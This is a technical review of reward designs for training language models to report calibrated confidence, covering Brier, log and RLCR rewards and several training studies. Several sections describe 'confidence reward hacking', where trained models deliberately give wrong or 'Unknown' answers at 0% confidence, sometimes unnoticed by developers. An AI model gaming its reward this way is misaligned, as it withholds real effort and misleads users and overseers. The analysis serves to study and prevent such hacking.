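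The training runs were also short. Terven and colleagues used 504 questions, and Wu and colleagues reported at most 60 steps. At the start of such a run, a model that answers too often gains the most reward by abstaining more at every threshold. Adjusting how often it abstains to each threshold adds less reward, and the model must learn the effect of one number in the prompt to do it. A frontier model's response to a threshold may come from its developer's general training in following instructions, which covers a vast range of prompts.

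Moon's training experiment suggests that the choice of training thresholds matters. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B without rewards, teaching it to copy the right decision at each threshold, as calculated from an adjusted estimate of *p*. A model trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 behaved erratically between and below those values, answering 17% of questions at *t* = 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5. A second model, trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Only 0.1% of its questions had a reversal, compared with 14.6% for the first model. The extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement, because the second model also saw 50% more examples and Moon trained it only once.

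Even this model had not learned to apply the threshold reliably. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% of the time at *t* = 0.75. A threshold is a poor way to measure confidence if one unrelated sentence can override it, even if the replies look orderly without that sentence.

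## When the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence

A model that states its confidence in an answer has also chosen that answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. The proof that the Brier score rewards honest reports assumes the answer is fixed, so it doesn't cover this choice.

Under the Brier score alone, an honest report has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). In the running example, that is about −0.25 for the questions at 0.45 and 0.55, and −0.05 for the one at 0.95. The maximum reward is 0, and a model can earn it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong (*p* = 0), such as "banana" for the capital of Peru, and reporting 0% confidence. An ideal maximiser therefore answers wrongly on purpose whenever it isn't certain of the right answer. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

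The same problem arises when an expert recommends an action and predicts its result, a case Oesterheld and Conitzer consider in *Decision Scoring Rules*. In one of their examples, the best action leads to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to turn out badly. If the client pays by the Brier score, scaled so that a perfect prediction earns 1, an expert who predicts honestly earns 1/*m* on average for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

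### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues fix this by adding 1 point for a correct answer, which gives the same reward as averaging over every threshold. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Their theorem supposes that each answer the model could give has its own success probability, and it has two parts:

1. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*.
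2. Among answers with honest reports, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², as in the averaging derivation. The second term is zero only for an honest report, which proves the first part. An honest report earns *p*² on average, which rises with *p*, and this proves the second part. The model therefore can't earn more by sacrificing one goal for the other. If the model's best answer has success probability *p*\*, no response can earn more than *p*\*² on average, and only a best answer with an honest report earns that much.

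Suppose the model's best answer to a question has *p* = 0.55 and its next best has *p* = 0.30. With honest confidence reports, these answers earn about 0.30 and 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing. The advantage of trying gets small on hard questions, however. If the best answer has *p* = 0.05, an honest attempt earns only 0.0025 more on average than a deliberately wrong answer, compared with 0.05 more under an accuracy-only reward.

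### When the confidence penalty is too heavy

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier penalty and leave the point for correctness alone. The reward still favours honest reports for any given answer, but the best expected reward becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or

*p*(2*p* − 1),

which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberate error at 0% earns 0, so on those questions it is the better choice.

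If the Brier penalty has weight *k*, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has a maximum expected reward of *p*(1 − *k* + *kp*). When *k* is at most 1, this maximum never falls as *p* rises. With a larger *k*, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than any answer with *p* between 0 and (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.2 for a weight of 1.25. RLCR gives 1 point for correctness and a weight of 1 to the Brier penalty, so it uses the largest weight that never rewards deliberate errors over honest attempts.

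The logarithmic score is worse. If a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one ln(1 − *q*), the best expected reward is

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is negative for every *p* between 0 and about 0.648. The table applies these formulas to the running example. In every row, a deliberate error at 0% earns 0.

| Reward | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.95 | Deliberate error pays best |
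|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 | at any *p* below 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | never |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | below 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.24 | −0.14 | 0.75 | below 0.648 |

A larger reward for correctness reduces the problem with the log score but never removes it. A model that has reported 1% does better to be wrong unless correctness is worth at least 4.6 points, and this figure grows without limit as the report approaches 0%. Damani and colleagues state that the method works with any proper scoring rule that has an upper limit on how much more a wrong answer can score than a right one at the same reported confidence. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1.

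The hack also requires an answer to which the model assigns a probability near zero. On an open question, the model can give a nonsense answer. But if the grader accepts only "true" or "false" and one answer has *p* = 0.7, the other has *p* = 0.3. The expected Brier or log score is the same for both answers when the model reports its true confidence, so any reward for correctness makes the more likely answer better.

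### One test for any proper rule

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. As before, let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. They ask for three properties:

- *Interpretability*: as the report rises, *f* rises and *g* falls.
- *Properness*: for a given answer, an honest report has the highest expected reward.
- *Best effort*: the expected reward from an honest report, *V*(*p*), rises with *p*.

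They call a reward with all three properties "non-hackable". A weak version allows ties, so *f* and *V* can stay flat but not fall, *g* can stay flat but not rise, and an honest report must do at least as well as any other. Accuracy-only reward meets the weak version but not the strict one, because it doesn't depend on the report.

Tan and colleagues prove that properness implies interpretability, so the new requirement is best effort. In Savage's picture, the tangent to *V* at *q* goes from *g*(*q*) at *p* = 0 to *f*(*q*) at *p* = 1, so the slope of *V* at *q* is *f*(*q*) − *g*(*q*). Since *f* rises with the report and *g* falls, this slope is smallest at the left-hand end. So to test for best effort, we only need to check that *V* doesn't fall there.

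A proper rule is therefore weakly safe exactly when, at a report close to 0%, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails, because a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding 1 point for correctness makes both earn 0, so the rule passes. The capped logarithmic rule that Wu and colleagues derived also passes, because it gives 0 for both right and wrong answers at the lowest permitted report.

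Tan and colleagues use an example to show why a falling curve is dangerous. A model with *p* = 0.4 could make an honest attempt half the time, write gibberish the rest of the time, and truthfully report 20%. If *V*(0.2) is higher than *V*(0.4), this mixture earns more than always trying. Because the curve bends upwards, always writing gibberish and reporting 0% would earn even more. They also warn that the loophole may increase the reward on only some questions. Overall accuracy could then keep rising during training while the model stops attempting the hard ones, and a developer might not notice.

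### Safe rules as averages of three-outcome rewards

Tan and colleagues also prove that the weakly safe rewards are exactly the weighted averages of three-outcome rewards, plus an offset. With the standard payments of 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), and weight *w*(*t*) on threshold *t*, these rewards are

*f*(*q*) = *f*₀ + ∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) d*t*,

*g*(*q*) = *g*₀ − ∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

The fixed offsets *f*₀ and *g*₀ apply to every right answer and every wrong answer, respectively, and *f*₀ must be at least as large as *g*₀.

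Such averages are safe. At each threshold, an honest reporter's expected reward is zero or the expected reward for answering, whichever is higher. Neither amount falls as *p* rises, so the average across thresholds doesn't either, and an offset that favours right answers can't change that.

The converse follows from the condition for properness, under which a slight increase in the report lowers the reward for a wrong answer *q*/(1 − *q*) times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. That ratio is exactly the error penalty at threshold *q*. Raising the report a little is therefore the same as agreeing to answer at one more threshold. Adding up these small steps from 0% gives the whole reward apart from the offsets, and the test at 0% is the requirement that *f*₀ be at least *g*₀. (The proof assumes that *f* and *g* change smoothly. A single three-outcome reward, with all its weight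 on one threshold, is a limiting case.)

The unsafe Brier rewards go wrong because they fine the model for right answers. RLCR has weight 2(1 − *t*) and no offset. The Brier score alone has the same weights, but with a fine of 1 point for every right answer. Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR doubles the weights and adds the same fine. The log score would require an infinite fine.

### Why "I don't know" removes the temptation

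A three-outcome reward reveals less about the model's confidence than RLCR does, but it never gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A deliberate error loses λ and "I don't know" loses nothing, so an ideal maximiser abstains when its best answer has a negative expected reward.

Under an unsafe confidence reward, a model can in effect abstain by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence. With a doubled Brier penalty, the ideal policy is to write anything wrong, such as "Unknown", at 0% when *p* is below 0.5, and otherwise to give its best answer with its true confidence. The observer then learns *p* when it is at least 0.5, but otherwise learns only that it is below 0.5. If the model writes a plausible false answer instead of "Unknown", a reader who overlooks the 0% could also be misled.

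Tan and colleagues suggest using the loophole when a developer wants a model to abstain rather than speculate. They start from a safe rule, choose a report τ, and subtract *f*(τ) from the reward for a right answer and *g*(τ) from the reward for a wrong one. The new *V* decreases until τ and increases after it, and they describe τ as the threshold below which abstaining is better than answering.

That description seems mistaken, because *V* rises above its value at zero only at a higher *p* than the one where it stops falling. If the starting rule is RLCR, an honest attempt earns (*p* − τ)² under the new rule, while "Unknown" at 0% earns τ², so abstaining is better until *p* reaches 2τ. A developer who wants a cutoff of 0.5 has to set τ to 0.25, which gives the doubled Brier penalty again, apart from a change of scale and a constant. It would be simpler to keep RLCR and give a fixed reward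 of 0.25 for an explicit "I don't know". An honest attempt earns *p*² under RLCR, so the model would abstain below 0.5 without having to submit its abstention as a wrong answer.

### Forecasters who can influence the result

The theory of proper rules was developed for people who couldn't choose the event they were predicting. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted to score students on their degrees of belief. They called a scoring system admissible if students at any level of knowledge maximize their expected score only by reporting those beliefs honestly. They found the necessary and sufficient condition for admissibility on questions with two possible answers, and a method for generating any number of admissible systems.

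Their general formula is almost the same as the weighted average above, as Tan and colleagues point out, but it doesn't guarantee best effort. That guarantee is hardly necessary with two listed answers, because the examiner chooses the statement to which the student assigns a probability, and the student can't replace it with one that is certainly false.

Prediction markets may give forecasters a reason to influence the events they predict. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, observe that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They characterize the proper scoring rules that are "principal-aligned", which give a forecaster no reason to take actions that harm the person paying for the forecast.

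Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of a scheme with this protection, relative to one without it, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Comparing schemes this way requires a measure of how strongly each rewards honesty, which they define in an erratum by how much a truthful forecaster can gain over one who always gives the same report. By that definition RLCR provides an incentive of 0.25, because a model that always reports 50% loses 0.25 relative to a truthful one when *p* is 0 or 1, and any other fixed report can lose more. The extra cost is no obstacle when a developer trains one model, since the rewards are numbers rather than payments.

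Oesterheld and Conitzer explain safe rules in terms of shares. They prove that a rule for rewarding an expert who recommends an action is proper exactly when it gives or sells the expert shares in the client's project. For a model, a share would pay 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under RLCR, reporting *q* amounts to buying 2*q* shares for a total of *q*². The price of each additional share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the model buys more. A model with *p* = 0.55 does best to keep buying until the price reaches 0.55, which reveals *p*. It then owns 1.1 shares, so it also gets a higher reward if the answer is right.

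Under the Brier score alone, a report of *q* corresponds to 2*q* − 1 shares. A report of 10% corresponds to −0.8 shares, so the model has in effect sold shares short and profits if its answer is wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against allowing short sales when a client consults several experts. The test at 0% rules them out for a single model.

They also prove that no proper rule can strictly reward an expert for predicting anything about the recommended action's outcome except its expected value. This limit doesn't matter when an answer is either right or wrong, because the expected value is then *p*, which determines the whole distribution. It will matter if graders start giving partial credit. If an answer could earn 0, ½ or 1, the reward could elicit an expected mark of ½, but not whether the model was certain of ½ or thought 0 and 1 equally likely.

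Competition is another solution when several advisers are available. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that an adviser rewarded for accuracy has a reason to steer a decision-maker towards predictable actions. Scoring several advisers against each other in a zero-sum contest removes this incentive. In RLCR, by contrast, one model both makes the choice and predicts its success.

### What happened when models trained on unsafe rewards

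Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small models. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four sets of questions, Qwen 3 (4B) on two and Gemma 4 (E2B) on one. The question sets BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA asks questions about supplied texts, and HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the texts. Both relevant texts remain for its easy questions, one for its medium questions and neither for its hard questions. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 100.

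As the theory predicts, after training on the Brier score or the log score alone, Qwen 2.5 was right on at most 3 responses in 10,000 on every set of questions, but its calibration was excellent. Its calibration error on BigMath was 0.0049, about as low as it could go, because the grader treated a stated 0 as a probability of 0.00495.

The results were less tidy when correctness also earned a point. The table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy after training on each reward.

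| Questions | Accuracy only | RLCR | Twice the Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
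| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified match the theory most closely. Compared with accuracy-only training, the doubled Brier penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The log score, which has a higher cutoff, caused a larger reduction at every level. By the end of training, some responses gave "Unknown" as the answer, with a confidence of 0.

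On BigMath and HotpotQA, the doubled penalty did almost no harm. Yet accuracy on the hard BigMath questions was only about 32%, so many must have had a *p* below 0.5, where a deliberate error would have earned more. Damani and colleagues had also tried unsafe rewards and, according to Tan and colleagues, found no concrete evidence of hacking. On DeepMath, the model gave up more often than the theory predicts. An ideal maximiser would still answer the questions with *p* above 0.5, but the trained model gave up on almost all of them.

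Tan and colleagues leave open when the hack appears. One possibility is that the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones, so it has to treat them all as average and would either try them all or give up on them all. The figures fit this. With accuracy-only training, the model got about two thirds right on BigMath and HotpotQA, above the cutoffs of both unsafe rewards, and less than half right on the two sets where the hack appeared. But this can't be the full explanation, because the model was right on only 25% of the BigMath questions before reinforcement learning. Deliberate errors would have earned more at that stage, and training still led it to answer properly.

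Tan and colleagues tested a safer version of the log score, dividing it by ln 202 (about 5.3) while still giving a full point for a right answer. The curve then falls only when *p* is below 1/203, just under the lowest confidence the model could report, 1/202. As intended, accuracy stayed close to that of the accuracy-only model on all four sets.

A reward that is safe in theory can still work badly in training, though. The reward that gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one passes every test above, but on DeepMath it produced accuracies of only 33% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones. The losses in accuracy were not concentrated on the hard questions, so this doesn't look like selective hacking. Best effort guarantees that a better answer gets a higher reward, but not that the difference is large enough for training to find that answer.

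### Why safe rules can leave different biases

Tan and colleagues arrange the safe rewards on a scale from accuracy-only reward at the overconfident end to the rule with *q* + ln(1 − *q*) at the underconfident end, with RLCR in the middle. Two families of rules fill the gaps, each with a parameter *k*, and increasing *k* moves a rule further from RLCR. An ideal maximiser would report *p* under every reward except accuracy-only, because the others are all strictly proper.

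The rules distribute the curvature of *V* differently, and that curvature determines how much a false report loses. RLCR spreads it evenly. On the underconfident side, the curvature increases towards *p* = 1, so a report that is too high crosses the more curved part. On the overconfident side, the curvature increases towards *p* = 0.

The table gives these losses for a model with *p* = 0.7. The last two columns come from Qwen 2.5's training on BigMath. They show the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, and its resolution, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC).

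| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 points | 0.53 |
| Overconfident, *k* = 1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 points | 0.67 |
| Overconfident, *k* = 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 points | 0.75 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 points | 0.82 |
| Underconfident, *k* = 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 points | 0.83 |
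| *q* and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 points | 0.85 |

The trained model's bias roughly follows the scale, except that the last rule should have produced the most underconfidence and did not. Tan and colleagues found similar trends with the other models and questions, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses were not in the required format.

They suggest that a model which is unsure of its own success probability will lean towards the error with the smaller penalty. But being unsure is not enough to produce a bias. Suppose a model can't tell whether a question has *p* = 0.5 or *p* = 0.9, and the two kinds are equally common. Its overall chance of being right is then 0.7, so its best report under any strictly proper rule is 70%.

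Imprecise reports can give the model a reason to aim for a number other than its true confidence. Suppose *p* is 0.7, but the model's reports land 20 points above or below the number it aims for, equally often. Under RLCR, it should still aim for 70%. Under the rule with *q* + ln(1 − *q*), it should aim for 60%, because aiming for 70% would sometimes produce a report of 90%, which loses a lot of reward when the answer is wrong. Under the overconfident rule with *k* = 4, it should aim for about 74%. Models sample their confidence as they sample any other text, so some scatter is likely.

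The experiments don't show that this asymmetry caused the biases, because the rules also differ in how heavily they penalize any false report. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5's average confidence on BigMath was 70 points above its accuracy. The overconfident rule with *k* = 1000 penalizes a 20-point error about a tenth as much as RLCR does, so training on it may have removed less of the model's initial overconfidence. A fairer comparison would scale the rules to penalize small errors about equally on average, and also start from a model that understates its confidence.

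## How well training models to state probabilities has worked

A model that perfectly maximised RLCR's reward, which is correctness minus a Brier penalty, would pick its best answer and report its true confidence in it. Several groups have trained models with this reward or a similar one, but all of those models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are only weak evidence about the largest models.

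The methods differ in how the score affects the stated number. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores whole sampled responses, each with an answer and a confidence. In supervised training, the developer directly adjusts the probability the model assigns to each number it could have written. A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate predictor, which may be a classifier (here, a second language model that reads the question and the response), a probe (a simple formula applied to the answering model's internal activity) or a critic (a network that some reinforcement learning algorithms already train to predict the reward).

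Most of these studies report *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy, so ECE means little without a measure of resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One such measure is AUROC, where 0.50 is chance.

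### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, which lacks some of the relevant texts, and tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant texts present. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only for accuracy. The RLCR model answered 62.1% of questions correctly and the other model 63.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

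The accuracy-only model's ECE of 0.37 is a weak baseline. It equals the share of questions that model got wrong, and the model's AUROC was 0.50. Writing "100%" beside every answer would produce both figures, and writing "62%" every time would have removed nearly all of the calibration error. A fairer comparison for RLCR is a constant 62%, which would give an average Brier penalty of about 0.235. RLCR's penalty was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.69, so its stated confidence does contain information about individual answers, but the gain is much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

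The next table shows how the same model did on six sets of questions unlike its training data. The last two columns are for classifiers that judged the accuracy-only model's responses. Damani and colleagues trained one with the log score and the other with the Brier score.

| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, accuracy only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, log classifier | ECE, Brier classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
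| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

RLCR's calibration was worst on the easiest set and the hardest. If it was consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA and consistently overconfident on SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% on the first, where it got 91% right, and about 46% on the second, where it got 12% right. It was less confident on the harder questions, but its confidence fell far less than its accuracy. The accuracy-only model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it is highly confident on every set and gets about 90% of that one right. RLCR's resolution held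 up much better than its calibration, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on the six unfamiliar sets.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to write about its uncertainty. The RLCR-trained model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 without that written analysis at test time, whereas the accuracy-only model's ECE was still 0.34 with one.

The ECE of 0.03 may be close to a best case. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. Compared with accuracy-only training, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B. AUROC was 0.58 for both models, so their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

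### What a separate predictor can do

On questions like those in training, the classifiers did about as well as RLCR or better. On HotpotQA, the log classifier had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, both close to RLCR's. After training on mathematics, each classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 on mathematics questions and had a clearly better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR reached 0.78 only after Damani and colleagues trained the model to copy 500 examples in which a stronger model had written the analysis of uncertainty. That version's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Much of the loss came from the model putting stray numbers in the answer field, and a one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

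The Brier classifier's ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA is by far the best in its row, but this may be a coincidence. A predictor that gives low probabilities on unfamiliar material will look well calibrated wherever most answers are wrong. On GSM8K, the same classifier gave probabilities that were far too low, and its ECE was 0.63.

A classifier also requires running a second 7-billion-parameter model, while RLCR needs only the text the model already writes. That text seems to make information about correctness easier to find. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from RLCR's responses, even with the stated confidence removed, than from the accuracy-only model's responses. The advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters, presumably because a larger classifier can detect the weak points in a solution without help.

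### From mathematics to facts

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the reward they derived by averaging over thresholds, which is the same as RLCR's. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and then on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. They also used the critic of a model trained on accuracy alone to estimate confidence. A critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, this is a Brier penalty, so the critic's prediction should approach the probability of success.

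The table compares these models with two larger ones from 2025 that Wu and colleagues only prompted to state their confidence. The table's calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures above.

| Source of confidence | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
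| Qwen3-4B, accuracy only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state it | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |

On mathematics, the small trained model ranked its answers better than either large model, and its calibration was close to GPT-5's. Wu and colleagues emphasise how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model withholds answers below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio improved by 0.80 for the trained model and 0.21 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much better ratio, and a reader would still find more errors among the small model's answers. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio rose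 from about 0.65 to 1.5 for the small model and from about 2.1 to 2.6 for GPT-5.

The training transferred only partly to SimpleQA. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time (AUROC 0.704), which is useful for choosing which answers to check. But its stated confidences were far too high. With an accuracy of 5.8% and a calibration error of 0.459, its average confidence must have been around 50%. Its Brier penalty was 0.341, whereas always writing "6%" would have given a penalty of about 0.055. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. Their results support this better for ranking answers than for calibration in the usual sense.

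The critic was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME and AIME 2025, but the stated confidence was better calibrated on AIME 2024, with an error of 0.032 against the critic's 0.070. On SimpleQA, the critic had the larger calibration error but ranked answers slightly better. In both this study and that of Damani and colleagues, the order of a model's confidences carried over to new subjects better than their level. This may be because cues such as an unfamiliar name or a shaky derivation are informative in many subjects, but the success rate associated with each cue varies.

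Wu and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each step of a solution, although they could grade only the final answer. They first scored the product of these confidences. A model can overstate its confidence in every step and still have a low product, since ten steps at 80% multiply to only 11%. Scoring the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to mark its weakest step. When GPT-5 judged the steps, AUROC rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the lowest confidence. Calibration error was still 0.258 with the better method.

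### Whether the confidence reward costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy, as did Wu and colleagues. But in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) reported a loss of accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR. They argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident. Such a model can improve its calibration by giving its more confident responses less often, which lowers accuracy if those responses are also more often right.

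The argument leaves out the other way of closing the gap, which is to become more accurate. Let *c* be the model's average confidence on a question and *a* its accuracy, and take (*c* − *a*)² as the calibration error. The gradient that Ma and colleagues use changes *c* but treats *a* as fixed. If both can change, the alignment between the two training directions, in the measure they use, is

2(*c* − *a*) *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*),

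where *d* is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since *d* can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model, so the supposed conflict disappears.

RLCR could still slow learning on hard questions for a different reason. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one, whereas under accuracy-only reward the difference is always 1. A model that states 10% therefore has only a fifth of the usual incentive to be right, although one that states 90% has a stronger incentive than usual. This might matter on competition problems that the model usually fails, but Wu and colleagues used the same reward on such problems and got 75.5% right on AIME 2024, against 70.5% with accuracy-only training. That competition has only 30 problems, so neither study settles whether RLCR slows learning on hard questions.

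Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the words of a response separately, those in the reasoning and answer for correctness and those stating the confidence for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training, beat RLCR's accuracy by 4.3%, and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model.

Ma and colleagues' calibration reward also uses the share of right answers in each group of sampled responses, which is a less noisy target than whether a single answer is right. But that share is the model's success rate on the question, not the chance that a particular answer is right. If three of eight responses are right, the target is 0.375 for all eight, even if the model could tell which ones were better. The reward combines this share with each answer's own result, which preserves some incentive to tell the answers apart.

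An earlier method, *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025), trained confidence with a capped log score and no reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues tested the same approach with a Brier score, starting from their accuracy-trained model. When the score affected the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. When it affected only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. Separate rewards worked worse than RLCR in this test but better in the study by Ma and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Damani and colleagues trained the confidence after the answers instead of alongside them. They suspect that their accuracy-trained model was a poor starting point.

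They also tried rewarding correctness plus a log score, the combination that can reward deliberate errors. In an artificial task, the model saw at most five draws and had to predict the next one from five options. With the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, while the model trained with RLCR predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07.

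### Training the numbers directly

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. Their model answers a question, a grader marks the answer, and the training program reads off the probability the model gave to each confidence it could have written next. Let *r*ᵢ be the probability of writing the number *i* on a scale from 0 to *N*, and let *x* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might have written:

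Σ *r*ᵢ (*x* − *i*/*N*)².

Suppose an answer is wrong, and the model had an 80% chance of writing "90%" and a 20% chance of writing "50%". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. Shifting probability from "90%" to "50%" reduces the loss, and the program can calculate this effect without sampling either number. Because the loss is an average, its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on a single number. Li and colleagues prove that this number is the one nearest to *p*.

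Training with this method took Li and colleagues only four minutes on four GPUs, using 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, and from 0.277 to 0.108 on average across HotpotQA and four other datasets. On HotpotQA, Ministral-8B improved even more, from 0.677 to 0.103, but Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 0.631 to 0.421. The loss doesn't reward right answers, and Llama's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points on every dataset.

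Llama's internal activity already contained much of the information that it learned to express as stated confidence. A linear layer that read the model's final internal state had an average ECE of 0.131 when it started from the model's own output weights, close to the 0.108 from full training. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Stated confidence evidently doesn't require special access to the model's own thinking, and can be useful as an outside judgment of how hard a question is or how plausible an answer looks.

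### Scales with only a few numbers

Models often use a few round numbers even when they could write any percentage. If a model writes only 50%, 80% or 95%, its best choice under RLCR is again the nearest number, so it switches from 50% to 80% at *p* = 0.65 and from 80% to 95% at *p* = 0.875. In the running example, it writes 50% for both 0.45 and 0.55, and 95% for 0.95. The score is still proper in the sense that the nearest available number earns the most, but it is no longer strictly proper, because the same report is best for a range of probabilities.

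Such a model can also be miscalibrated without misreporting. At *p* = 0.20, it does best to write 50%, which overstates its confidence by 30 points. An observer with enough marked answers could work out how often answers with each of the three labels are right and correct the numbers, but could not recover differences in confidence between answers with the same label.

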